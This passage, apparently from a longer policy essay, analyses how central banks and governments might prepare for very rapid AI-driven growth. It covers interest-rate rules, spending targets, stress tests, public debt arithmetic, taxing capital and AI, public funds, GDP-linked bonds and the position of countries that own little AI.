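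Lenzu adds that an overheating economy and one whose capacity is growing can look identical in the data for years. Suppose output grows by 5% in a year when the central bank expected capacity to grow by 2%. If capacity also grew by 5%, raising rates would put people out of work needlessly, but if it grew by only 2%, leaving rates unchanged would increase inflation.

High unemployment is usually a sign that the economy could produce more, but it would be a less reliable sign if AI were taking jobs. Suppose unemployment rises from 4% to 10%. If the cause is that customers are buying less, lower interest rates should bring many of the jobs back. But if machines now do the work for less than people can live on, lower rates may just lead firms to buy more machines.

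### The dispute within the Federal Reserve

Kevin Warsh, who became chair of the Federal Reserve in 2026, has argued that AI could let the economy grow faster without adding to inflation, which might allow lower interest rates. Vice Chair Philip Jefferson said in November that permanently faster productivity growth could instead raise rates, even if inflation fell, because firms would want to borrow more to invest. Governor Michael Barr has also argued that AI may raise the neutral rate, the interest rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy.

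Both effects could happen together. A well-known rule of thumb, proposed by the economist John Taylor in 1993, sets the central bank's interest rate at

*i* = *n* + *π* + ½(*π* − 2) + ½*y*,

where *n* is the neutral real rate, *π* is inflation and *y* is how far output exceeds capacity, all in per cent. Suppose AI raises the neutral rate by one percentage point. If it also lowers inflation by one point, the rule calls for a cut of half a point, as Warsh's argument suggests. If it lowers inflation by only half a point, the rule calls for a rise of a quarter of a point. The break-even fall in inflation is two thirds of a point.

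So far, inflation has not fallen. The Federal Reserve raised rates in September 2026 and held them at 3.75% to 4% in October. Warsh (2026) said that month, in *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*, that productivity growth was strong but inflation had been above the 2% goal for close to six years. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers* that almost all officials at the October meeting thought further rises would probably be appropriate. Most of them blamed energy prices for the inflation, and many also blamed demand from the AI build-out.

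Jefferson's point about borrowing also has some support. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for September note that market commentators partly attributed higher government bond yields to heavy borrowing for AI infrastructure. But this upward pressure may not last. Lenzu points out that a one-off gain in productivity would raise the neutral rate only temporarily, whereas permanently faster growth would raise it permanently. Warsh could still be right about rates once construction slows and the productivity gains arrive.

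Higher rates may also do little to slow AI investment. A firm that expects a 20% return on a data centre will build it whether a loan costs 5% or 6%, but a family may not be able to afford the larger mortgage payment. Paul Donovan of UBS, quoted by Lichtenberg, thinks offsetting AI demand would require near-recessionary conditions in the parts of the economy that do respond to higher rates.

These disagreements are about a percentage point or so. If the neutral rate moved as far as long-term real rates do in the shared boom, Taylor's rule would call for a policy rate five points higher. In the concentrated boom, the neutral real rate would fall to 0%. With inflation at 2%, the central bank could then cut its rate by only about two points before reaching zero, instead of four.

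### Targeting spending instead of inflation

Basil Halperin, one of the economists who argued that transformative AI would raise real interest rates, doubts that central banks should hold inflation steady when productivity grows quickly in only some industries. The Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) gives the example of a town with 100 firms, one of which becomes more productive.

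Suppose that firm becomes twice as productive, so it should charge half as much as the others. If the central bank keeps the average price stable, the other 99 firms must each raise their prices by about 0.5% to offset the fall. If deciding on new prices and relabeling shelves costs each firm $1,000, the town spends $100,000. If the central bank lets the average price fall by 0.5% instead, only one firm has to change its price, and the town spends $1,000.

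A central bank could target nominal GDP, the value of everything the economy produces at current prices. Inflation would then fall automatically when output grew unusually fast. The economist George Selgin made a similar case in his book *Less Than Zero*, arguing that falling prices spread the gains from productivity to everyone who buys things. Halperin adds that wages and debts fixed in money terms are another reason to favour something like a nominal GDP target.

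The example depends on uneven productivity growth. If AI made 90 of the 100 firms twice as productive, having the other ten double their prices would cost less than having the 90 halve theirs. Electronic shelf labels and AI shopping agents could also make price changes so cheap that the argument would matter much less.

elsiejang1's *A free market solution to AI benefit sharing* describes a discussion by the economist David Beckworth of monetary policy in a world with 6% growth. If a central bank targeted 4% annual growth in spending, prices would fall by about 2% a year, which people could probably get used to. Explosive growth would be a bigger problem, because at 30% growth the same target would make prices fall by 20% a year.

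Halperin treats a spending target and a target for money wages as versions of the same policy. The two targets are nearly the same when workers' share of income is stable, but not in the concentrated boom. The table shows where each target would leave the economy after five years of that boom, assuming every figure starts at 100 and the central bank hits its target.

| Target | Prices | Total spending | Average money wage |
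|---|---|---|---|
| 2% inflation | 110 | 410 | 83 |
| 4% spending growth | 33 | 122 | 25 |
| Constant money wages | 133 | 495 | 100 |

Real wages are a quarter lower than before in every row, but debts do not adjust. A fixed mortgage payment that had taken 30% of a worker's pay would take 36% under the inflation target and more than 100% under the spending target.

If prices fell by 20% a year, cash would gain 25% a year in purchasing power. Nobody would lend at the 0% real rate that the concentrated boom needs when they could earn a real 25% by keeping banknotes in a safe. Few households or firms could afford to borrow at 25%, and the boom might turn into a slump.

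A central bank could avoid this with a much higher spending target, but it would need to know how fast output was growing and how much of the income was going to workers. A wage target would be safer for debtors, but it would mean about 6% inflation a year. It also has a measurement problem, because the average wage rises when low-paid workers lose their jobs, even if nobody gets a raise.

In March 2026, Halperin was working on a paper about monetary policy for the singularity. In a boom, monetary policy's job would be to avoid making things worse by setting rates so low that they cause inflation or so high that they cause unnecessary unemployment. Halperin does not claim that it could solve the problem of distribution.

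### What central banks have considered

Central bankers have discussed extreme growth, but mostly without numbers. In a February 2025 speech, Barr set out two hypothetical scenarios, one in which AI mainly helps people do their existing work better and another in which it transforms the economy. The speech was useful for starting a discussion, but a bank could not have used it to stress-test its loans.

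In June 2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published a chart of possible paths for US income per person. In one, income rises sharply after a benign singularity, and in another it falls to zero because humanity has died out. Its economists put little weight on either path. Neither helps much in setting interest rates, because the chart does not cover wages, prices or who owns the AI.

Warsh offered something closer to a planning exercise in November 2026. Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) describes one scenario with widely shared gains and nearly full employment, another with fast growth and higher unemployment, and a third with a fall in share prices. They resemble the shared boom, the concentrated boom and the no boom case, but with growth merely above its long-run average. Rugaber reports that Federal Reserve staff have begun evaluating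 different AI scenarios. Adding a more extreme version would therefore take them little extra work.

An AI crash gets far more official attention than explosive AI growth. The BIS discussed the danger of a crash in its June 2026 annual report. The European Central Bank's November *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says that AI share prices depend on very ambitious earnings expectations. It also warns about circular financing, in which AI firms fund one another's purchases, making real demand hard to measure. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer that spends the money on the chipmaker's chips, the chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, though no outside customer has paid for anything.

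The ECB thinks banks have little direct exposure to a fall in AI assets but could suffer through their links with other financial firms. Its vice-president, Boris Vujčić, warned that households are more exposed because they hold more of their savings in investment funds that have bought AI shares and debt, according to The Brussels Times' *European Central Bank warns rush toward AI could prove costly for investors* (2026).

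Federal Reserve officials have similar concerns. 中财网's *美联储纪要鹰声大作* (2026), a Chinese report on the October minutes, says that almost all officials discussed what could happen if AI investments disappointed. Most noted that AI debt had grown quickly and that much of it involved complex and opaque arrangements.

Central banks can reasonably worry more about a crash than a boom. Crashes have happened many times, and one could come within months, while most economists think explosive growth is unlikely even by the late 2040s. But preparing for a crash is not enough to prepare for a boom. In a crash, a central bank can usually cut rates, which raises the value of the safe bonds that banks and insurers hold. In the shared boom, it would have to raise rates while those bonds were already losing value.

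### What they could prepare cheaply

Supervisors could begin by adding scenarios to the stress tests they already run. A fuller set would combine higher and lower rates with higher and lower share prices, which the Federal Reserve's 2022 test did not do. Higher rates with falling AI shares may be the most urgent combination, since inflation could cause AI valuations to collapse before the productivity gains arrive, as Lenzu warns. For the concentrated boom, supervisors would also need to test what happens to mortgages and consumer loans when AI shares rise but wages fall.

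The tests would need better data on who has lent to AI firms. Gomes (2026), in *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom*, argues that the Federal Reserve lacks this data. Part of the difficulty is that exposure to one company can be recorded as several kinds of investment. An insurer might own $1 billion of a technology company's bonds, $1 billion of securities backed by the company's data-centre leases and a $1 billion private loan that the company guarantees. The insurer's accounts would show three kinds of investment, but all three could lose money if the company got into trouble. Supervisors could ask large lenders to report their total exposure to each company, including leases and guarantees.

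Bank capital is more expensive, but it helps in a crash or in either boom. Suppose a bank has $1 trillion of loans and must hold capital worth 10% of them. If it holds exactly $100 billion and loses $10 billion, it has to raise new capital or cut its lending by about $90 billion. With an extra $10 billion of capital, it could absorb the loss and keep lending. Regulators in many countries can require such a buffer in good times and let banks use it in bad ones. The best time to build the buffer is while banks are profitable, as the ECB says euro-area banks are now.

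Central banks could also arrange to lend to pension funds, insurers and other non-banks in an emergency. The Bank of England opened applications for such a facility in January 2025, after the gilt crisis. It lends cash against gilts, so a fund that needs money for a few weeks does not have to sell them. Lending suits the shared boom better than buying bonds, because the central bank would not have to hold down yields that had good reason to rise. But staff need to test the facility with small loans beforehand, because a fund that discovers a paperwork problem during a panic may have to sell its bonds anyway.

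Publishing a plan would take the fewest resources of any step. The central bank could explain how it would respond if output grew by 10% a year while employment fell, which measures of wages and spending it would watch, and when it would reconsider its inflation target. The Federal Reserve has a convenient time to discuss such a plan, since Warsh has announced that one of its eight meetings in 2027, and probably two in 2028, will deal only with long-run strategy.

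### Alarming markets and encouraging risk

A central bank that publishes extreme scenarios might frighten investors. In February 2026, an essay by Citrini described a scenario with mass layoffs of office workers by 2028. It spread widely, and some people blamed it for a fall in share prices. If the essay did contribute to the fall, a similar document from a central bank might do more damage, because investors could assume that it was based on private information.

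The risk that investors will mistake a published AI scenario for a forecast is a good reason to take care in publishing it, but a weak reason to withhold it. Because the Federal Reserve publishes a severe stress scenario every year, investors do not take it as a forecast. A central bank could publish AI scenarios on a similar schedule, include good outcomes as well as bad ones, and keep individual firms' results private where publication might start a run. Investors would then be less likely to read the first official mention of a boom as a warning that one had begun.

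The objection that emergency lending encourages risky borrowing is harder to answer. Suppose a fund can earn an extra $10 million a year by borrowing to buy bonds, but has a 5% chance each year of a crisis that would cost it $200 million. The expected loss is also $10 million a year, so the fund has no reason to take the risk. If a central bank's lending facility cut the loss in a crisis to $20 million, the expected loss would fall to $1 million and the fund would gain an average of $9 million a year. Many funds would then borrow more, and the next crisis would be larger.

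A yearly fee of $9 million would remove the incentive, though nobody could calculate the right fee so precisely. The central bank could also lend at an above-market rate, accept only safe collateral worth more than the loan, and admit only funds that keep enough cash for a sharp rise in yields. The incentive would remain if the central bank refused to set up a facility, because funds saw the Bank of England intervene in 2022 and may expect the same help again for free.

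## Governments

Unlike a central bank, a government can tax those who gain from a boom and support those who lose. At 30% annual growth, it would soon have far more income to tax than any government has had before. But interest on its debt could rise years before the growth arrived, and much of the new income could go to companies and people it cannot easily tax.

### Debt while waiting for growth

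Economists usually measure public debt as a share of national output. Each year that share changes by

*d*(*r* − *g*) / (1 + *g*) − *b*,

where *d* is last year's debt ratio, *r* is the real interest rate on the debt, *g* is growth, and *b* is the primary balance, the surplus a government runs before it pays interest.

Suppose a government's debt is 100% of output and its primary balance is zero. If the real interest rate and growth are both 2%, the debt-to-output ratio stays constant. If investors begin to expect the shared boom, the real rate could jump to 7% while growth is still 2%. Once all the debt carries the new rate, the ratio rises by about 5 points a year. When growth reaches 30%, the ratio falls by about 18 points a year, even with the real rate at 7%.

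The dangerous period may therefore come before the boom. The debt-to-GDP ratio would rise from 100% to 127% over five years of waiting, and a single year of 30% growth would then bring it back to about 105%. But the government has to keep borrowing during the wait from lenders who cannot be sure the boom is coming, and it will still owe the extra debt if the boom never comes.

The government pays the new rate only on debt it refinances, so the rise in the ratio depends heavily on the length of its loans. If it refinances a fifth of its debt each year, the ratio rises by about 16 points over the five years instead of 27. If it refinances a twentieth, the ratio rises by about 4 points.

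Britain has some of this protection. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the UK's official budget forecaster, repeats an estimate in its October *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) that interest rates one percentage point higher would add about £16 billion to annual borrowing in the medium term. If all the debt repriced at once, the cost would be about £37 billion. The protection fades as older, low-interest bonds mature, and debt interest has already risen from 1.7% of GDP in 2019–20 to 3.5% in 2025–26. The OBR also notes that since 2022 governments have repeatedly delayed plans to cut borrowing.

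A government could borrow for longer, but that usually costs more. Suppose it moves debt worth 20% of GDP into thirty-year bonds that cost an extra percentage point in interest. It would pay an extra 0.2% of GDP a year, or 6% over the life of the bonds. In the shared boom, the bonds would save it about 5% of GDP during a five-year wait. On these numbers, the boom alone would not justify the switch, even if it were certain. Protection against ordinary debt scares is a better reason to switch, because they are far more common.

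### What would be left to tax

In the concentrated boom, the government's main tax base shrinks while another grows enormously. The table shows five years of that boom, with output starting at 100 and illustrative tax rates.

| | Before | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 371 |
| Wages | 60 | 45 |
| Capital income | 40 | 326 |
| Tax on wages, at one third | 20 | 15 |
| Tax on capital income, at 10% | 4 | 33 |
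| Total tax | 24 | 48 |

Revenue doubles, although it falls from 24% to 13% of output. Each unit of revenue should also buy more public services, since wages for nurses and teachers would probably have fallen too.

This assumes that the government can tax capital income where it arises. To collect the same 24 in revenue as before, it must tax about 90 of the 326 in capital income, a little over a quarter. If companies move the new profits abroad and the government can tax only the original 40, revenue drops to 19 just as more people need help.

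Real tax systems also rely on taxing wages. In the projections for Britain in the OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), the average effective tax rate is 46% on wages and salaries and 27% on profits. In the United States, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026), the top federal rate is 37% on wages, 21% on corporate profits and 23.8% on long-term capital gains.

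*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) estimates what this difference could cost the United States. In one scenario, AI adds half a percentage point to annual productivity growth in most of the private sector, and the richest fifth of people get all the extra income. After thirty years, federal debt as a share of GDP is 49 percentage points below the official projection of 175%. In another scenario, the boost to growth is twice as large but all the gains go to capital, and debt falls below the projection by the same 49 points. If those larger gains had gone to both the wages and the capital of the richest fifth, the reduction would have been 94 points.

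The result depends on a tax rate of 15% for the new capital income, compared with 25.9% for the richest fifth's income as a whole. Dynan and colleagues reached 15% partly by assuming that half of the new income would be ordinary returns on new investment, which the US taxes at about 10%. They put the rate on exceptional profits and existing assets at 28%. A boom that made a few AI firms very profitable might therefore raise more tax than their estimate implies, if those firms could not shift their profits.

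Even broadly shared growth may reduce government debt less than it seems to. In the mildest of the four scenarios, debt falls by 39% of GDP, but 30 points of that come from benefits and public services growing more slowly than the economy, so that pensioners, for example, would fall behind workers. Congress has usually kept much of its spending roughly stable as a share of GDP, so it might well spend the gain.

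Governments would also face new costs. Economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve estimate that AI could cut US deficits by $2.2 trillion by 2036, but that the disruption it caused could cancel more than half of the saving (Fortune, 2026). The Yale Budget Lab found that US debt would level off as a share of the economy if productivity grew strongly without mass unemployment (Axios, *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook*, 2026). The debt outlook improved less when the lab assumed major job losses and support for the people affected.

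### What official budget offices have modelled

By early December 2026, neither the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) nor the OBR appears to have published a scenario with explosive growth.

CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects average US growth of 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036. Dynan and colleagues note that AI adds about 0.1 percentage points to annual productivity growth in that forecast. CBO also tests how its budget projections would change if the economy did worse than it expects, but the four scenarios in *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* do not include a boom. They add between $166 billion and $379 billion to ten-year deficits of $24.4 trillion, a change of less than 2%.

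The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has come closer to planning for explosive AI growth. Its central forecast has AI adding 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth, and its alternative scenarios go up to 0.8. In July 2026, the OBR also modelled a fall in wages and salaries from 40% of GDP to 20% by 2075–76. In that scenario, tax revenue fell from 38% of GDP to just under 35%.

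That is a severe case of displacement, but it takes 45 years and leaves GDP unchanged. The concentrated boom would reduce labour's share by more in five years, while making the economy nearly four times as large. At the OBR's tax rates, revenue in the example above would rise from about 38 to 109. The most useful addition to the OBR's scenario would therefore be a version with rapid growth in which most of the profits end up abroad. The OBR lists that as a risk but has not quantified it.

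It isn't clear who would ask for such a scenario. When a member of parliament asked whether the Treasury would commission the OBR to study AI's effect on the public finances, the Treasury replied that the OBR decides the content of its own report (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Elmendorf, a former CBO director, told The Center Square in July 2026 that he had seen no sign of Congress grappling with how AI would affect taxes and spending.

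### Taxing something other than wages

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood describe two stages. In the first, AI replaces much human labour, and governments rely more on taxing consumption. In the example above, if owners of capital spent 40% of their 326 and the government taxed that spending at 20%, it would collect 26, more than its entire revenue before the boom. The tax would not apply to reinvested profits, so it would do little to discourage investment. But owners who lived and spent abroad would not pay it. Workers would also pay the tax, so the government would need to return some of the money to poorer households.

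Korinek and Lockwood also distinguish AI that people use for themselves from AI that firms use to make other things. A tax on an AI tutor that a family pays for works like any sales tax, but a tax on the AI that runs a factory raises the cost of everything the factory makes, and other firms pass that cost on. This is a good argument against a general tax on computing power or on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. They would also heavily tax income from things in fixed supply, such as land, radio spectrum and unique datasets, because the tax cannot reduce the supply (examples from *Korinek & Lockwood — Public Finance in the Age of AI*, a summary of their paper).

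In the second stage, AI systems produce most of the value and use much of it themselves, so taxing human consumption may no longer raise enough. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing such systems to harvesting. A forest, for example, keeps growing if people leave enough trees. If the AI sector grows by 30% a year, taking 10 units from it today leaves it 37 units smaller in five years. A patient society would therefore tax lightly at first. But people who had just lost a quarter of their wages might not be able to wait, which is a reason to fund the first few years of support in some other way.

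AI companies have suggested similar taxes, though they have a financial interest in the outcome. In October 2025, Anthropic published a list of ideas for governments that included taxes on computing or tokens and public funds with stakes in AI. Dynan and colleagues quote its chief executive, Dario Amodei, arguing that billionaires should support a good version of progressive taxation because otherwise they will get "a bad version designed by a mob". A company loses nothing today by supporting a tax that would start only after a boom, so its support is weak evidence that it would accept the tax once it applied. Korinek holds an unpaid seat on Anthropic's economic advisory council, though Brookings states on its page for *Public finance in the age of AI* that the company had no input into the paper.

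### Preparations a government could make

The table gives a rough comparison of five preparations.

| Preparation | Cost now | Speed in a boom | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment system not tied to jobs | Low | Weeks, if staff have tested it | Easy |
| Standby tax and transfer laws | Very low | Months | Easy, perhaps too easy |
| Public fund with AI shares | High, with a risk of large losses | Fast once built, but building it takes years | Possible, but costly after a crash |
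| GDP-linked bonds | Probably a higher interest rate | Immediate, on bonds already sold | Hard until they mature |
| International tax agreement | Little money, much diplomacy | Years | Easy for a large country that wants to leave |

Unemployment insurance is a poor fit for lasting job losses. In the United States it generally pays about half of a worker's former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks, and it leaves out many gig workers. One advantage is that workers don't have to prove that AI caused their job loss.

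A universal payment would be too expensive today. Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying each person $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, which is about a sixth of US output and nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest. After five years of 30% annual growth, the same payments would cost between 4% and 5% of output. A government could therefore build the dormant payment system now and wait to start universal payments until the boom could finance them.

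A government that wants a support system ready for workers displaced by AI would have to keep it running before it is needed. Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme that retrained workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade and topped up the wages of older ones, has been closed to anyone laid off after June 2022 because Congress let it lapse. Dynan and colleagues suggest that a modern version could start small and expand if AI displaced many workers.

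Norway has the best-known precedent for a public fund. It taxes oil profits at 78%, owns large stakes in the fields, and has put the surplus into its sovereign wealth fund. The fund held about 21 trillion kroner at the end of 2025, roughly four times the country's annual output. The government aims to spend only about 3% of the fund a year.

Few countries could copy this for AI. An oil company cannot move an oil field to a country with lower taxes, and Norway had a surplus to invest. A government in deficit would have to borrow. If it borrowed 5% of GDP to buy AI shares and they rose to 2.4 times their price, as they do in Chen's model, it would gain 7% of GDP. That gain would replace less than a year and a half of the wage tax lost in the concentrated boom. If the shares halved instead, the government would lose 2.5% of GDP.

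Companies could pay some of their tax in shares, which would avoid the borrowing. In 2021 Sam Altman, also an interested party as head of OpenAI, proposed that large American companies give shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year to a fund for all adult citizens.

Ownership has one clear advantage over taxation. Companies shift profits between countries to pay less tax and leave more for their shareholders, so a government that owns shares gets its part wherever the company books the profit. But the government could become reluctant to regulate companies whose shares it holds, and it might use its votes for political ends.

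Dynan and colleagues raise the possibility of a trigger that would start government stock purchases once capital's share of income passed a set level. By then, the price of AI stocks would probably have risen.

A government can sell **GDP-linked bonds**, whose payments rise and fall with national output. These bonds help the government when growth disappoints, and they protect it while it waits for a boom because payments don't rise until output does. But in the concentrated boom scenario, a debt of 100 would grow to 371 while tax revenue only doubled. An ordinary thirty-year bond would also protect the government during the wait, and would let it keep the gains from the boom.

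The bonds would be more useful to their buyers. A worker or pension fund holding them would receive 3.7 times as much after wages had fallen by a quarter, which is close to the hedge that markets do not offer. The government would in effect be insuring its citizens with money from the owners of AI, so the insurance would depend on its ability to tax those owners.

Buyers would also need to trust the growth figures. In 2023, a London court ordered Argentina to pay about €1.3 billion to holders of growth-linked securities after a dispute over how it had calculated growth.

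### Whether a standby law would last

A parliament can pass a law that raises taxes on capital and starts payments when wages fall, but a later parliament can repeal it. In Britain, most income-tax thresholds rise with inflation by law unless the government decides otherwise. Governments chose to freeze most of them from 2021–22 until 2030–31, and the Office for Budget Responsibility expects the freezes to raise more than £60 billion by the end of that period. Ministers who override a rule to raise money may be even more tempted to override one that requires spending.

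Other rules have lasted longer. Britain's "triple lock" raises the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, earnings growth and 2.5%. It survived for about fifteen years, with one suspension, before the government announced the reforms described in the OBR's October report. Millions of pensioners would have noticed its removal at once, but few people have noticed the tax thresholds, and even fewer would notice the repeal of payments that had never started.

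This is a reason to begin with small payments, so that some voters already depend on the system. The law could also tie the tax to the payments, so that repealing the tax would visibly end them. Even a law that a later government could repeal would help, because stopping the payments would take a vote.

Dynan and colleagues warn that if governments wait for clear evidence and the gains go mainly to a few owners of capital, those owners may by then be powerful enough to block a response. They also say that selling off a public stake would usually face larger political and legal obstacles than cutting a tax rate. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, notes that governments created modern income taxes and the welfare state in response to major economic shifts, sometimes belatedly.

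### Countries that use AI but own little of it

A country without AI firms could face the higher interest rates of a boom without the 30% growth. If the world real interest rate rose to 7% and the country's growth stayed at 2%, its debt ratio would climb by about 5 percentage points a year. Korinek warned in 2025 that such countries could also lose from trade, because their exports would buy fewer imports. Barhoumi and colleagues add that robots could bring factories back to rich countries, which would deprive poorer countries of the manufacturing that many have relied on to grow.

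Suppose wages in such a country fall from 60 to 45 and its capital income stays at 40. At the tax rates used earlier, revenue falls from 24 to 19. People would still benefit from cheap AI services, but the government would have to find a way to tax those benefits before it could use them to pay its lenders.

The government could tax the services where people buy them. If households spent 10 on foreign AI services, a 20% sales tax would raise 2 of the missing 5. The government could also own foreign shares. If a fund worth 20% of GDP tripled in value and the government spent 3% of it a year, that would supply another 1.8. Many poor countries have no money for such a fund, and Barhoumi and colleagues expect existing debts to limit what these countries can do. For them, better tax collection and less short-term foreign borrowing are probably more realistic first steps.

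An international agreement could give these countries a share of the tax on AI profits, but recent experience is discouraging. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinational companies. In January 2026, they agreed to exempt groups based in the United States from much of it. The United States is home to most of the largest AI companies, so an agreement on AI profits would need its consent, even though it would have the most to lose. Its government might be more willing to sign before a boom, when nobody knows how large those profits will be.
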